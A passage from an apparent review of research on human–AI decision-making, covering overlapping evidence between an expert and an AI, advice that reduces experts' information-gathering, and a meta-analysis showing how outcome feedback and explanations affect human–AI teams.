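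The method also assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This was not quite true in the experiment, where people without the AI did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were easy for them too. The assumption is more doubtful when the expert and the AI rely on much of the same evidence.

### Overlapping information

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) modelled the effects of signal dependence neglect, which they call correlation neglect. In the model, advice helps only if the value of the AI's new information outweighs the harm from counting shared information twice.

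Suppose a doctor's own evidence adds 1.0 to the log-odds of a disease, and the AI's evidence also adds 1.0. If 0.8 of the AI's evidence comes from test results she has already read, the right total is 1.2. She gets 2.0 if she adds both in full, which is further from 1.2 than the 1.0 she would have had without the AI. If only 0.2 overlaps, the right total is 1.8, and 2.0 is much closer to it than 1.0 is.

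The best use of an AI therefore depends on how much of its information the expert already has:

- With little overlap, even a weak AI should advise the expert. A strong enough one should decide alone.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI does harm and the expert shouldn't see its advice. A better one should advise, and a very strong one should decide alone.
- With a lot of overlap, the AI should never advise. The expert should decide alone until the AI is good enough to take over.

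This could explain why advice improved some experts' decisions and worsened others' when the AI was about equally accurate. It also means an organisation may gain more from an AI that uses different evidence than from one that is slightly more accurate. In the model, a good enough AI always ends up deciding alone, but only because people never learn to allow for the overlap.

### Advice that stops people from looking

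Accurate advice can lead to worse decisions even when people interpret it perfectly. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) studied people who see AI advice and then decide how much more information to gather, which takes effort.

In one of their examples, treatment benefits a patient with a mild disease by 1 point and a patient with a severe disease by 3 points, but harms a patient with a third condition by 3 points. Of 100 patients, 30 have the mild disease, 10 the severe one and 60 the third condition. To simplify, suppose one test identifies the condition with certainty, and the doctor's effort in running it counts as a loss of half a point.

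Without the AI, the doctor can't safely treat anyone she hasn't tested. Testing gains 0.6 points per patient on average, so she tests everyone and treats the 40 who will benefit. The patients gain 60 points in total.

Suppose an AI correctly identifies the 10 severe cases. The doctor treats them without testing, for a gain of 30 points. Among the other 90 patients, testing would gain only a third of a point each, which isn't worth her effort. She therefore stops testing, and the 30 patients with the mild disease go untreated. The patients gain 30 points instead of 60, although neither the AI nor the doctor has made a mistake. The doctor is better off, counting the effort she saves, so she has no reason to object to the AI.

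Chen and colleagues proved that in their model this can't happen with only two possible states, such as true and false, but can happen with three. The fact-checking results are consistent with that. People spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%, but the drop in effort made their own information only slightly worse. The risk is greater for a doctor choosing among several diagnoses. She could be required to order the essential tests before seeing the advice, as a safeguard. Asking her only for a first opinion wouldn't help if she could form it without the tests.

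### Learning from outcomes

In most experiments, people never find out whether they or the AI were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues reviewed the 74 studies in the large synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that only ten gave participants such feedback (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2026). A typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice.

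The table compares people using AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. A positive number means the combination beat both.

| | Difference (Hedges' g) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations may help mainly when people can learn which ones to believe. Someone who has seen several persuasive arguments turn out wrong has reason to distrust the next one. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

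The evidence is tentative. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned feedback, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Only 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both explanations and feedback. Feedback may also help less than expected, since participants in the fact-checking experiment saw the right answer after every statement and still gave the AI's confident answers too little weight.

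Thirty cases may be too few for a person to tell that an AI is more accurate than they are. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, the person is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 30 yes-or-no cases they will disagree about 11 times, and the AI will be right in about seven of those. The person could reasonably put that down to luck. After 300 cases, the AI would have been right in about 72 disagreements and the person in about 42. That difference is much harder to dismiss, but few people would remember the count accurately. An organisation could keep it for them, provided it finds out the right answers and includes the cases in which nobody followed the AI.
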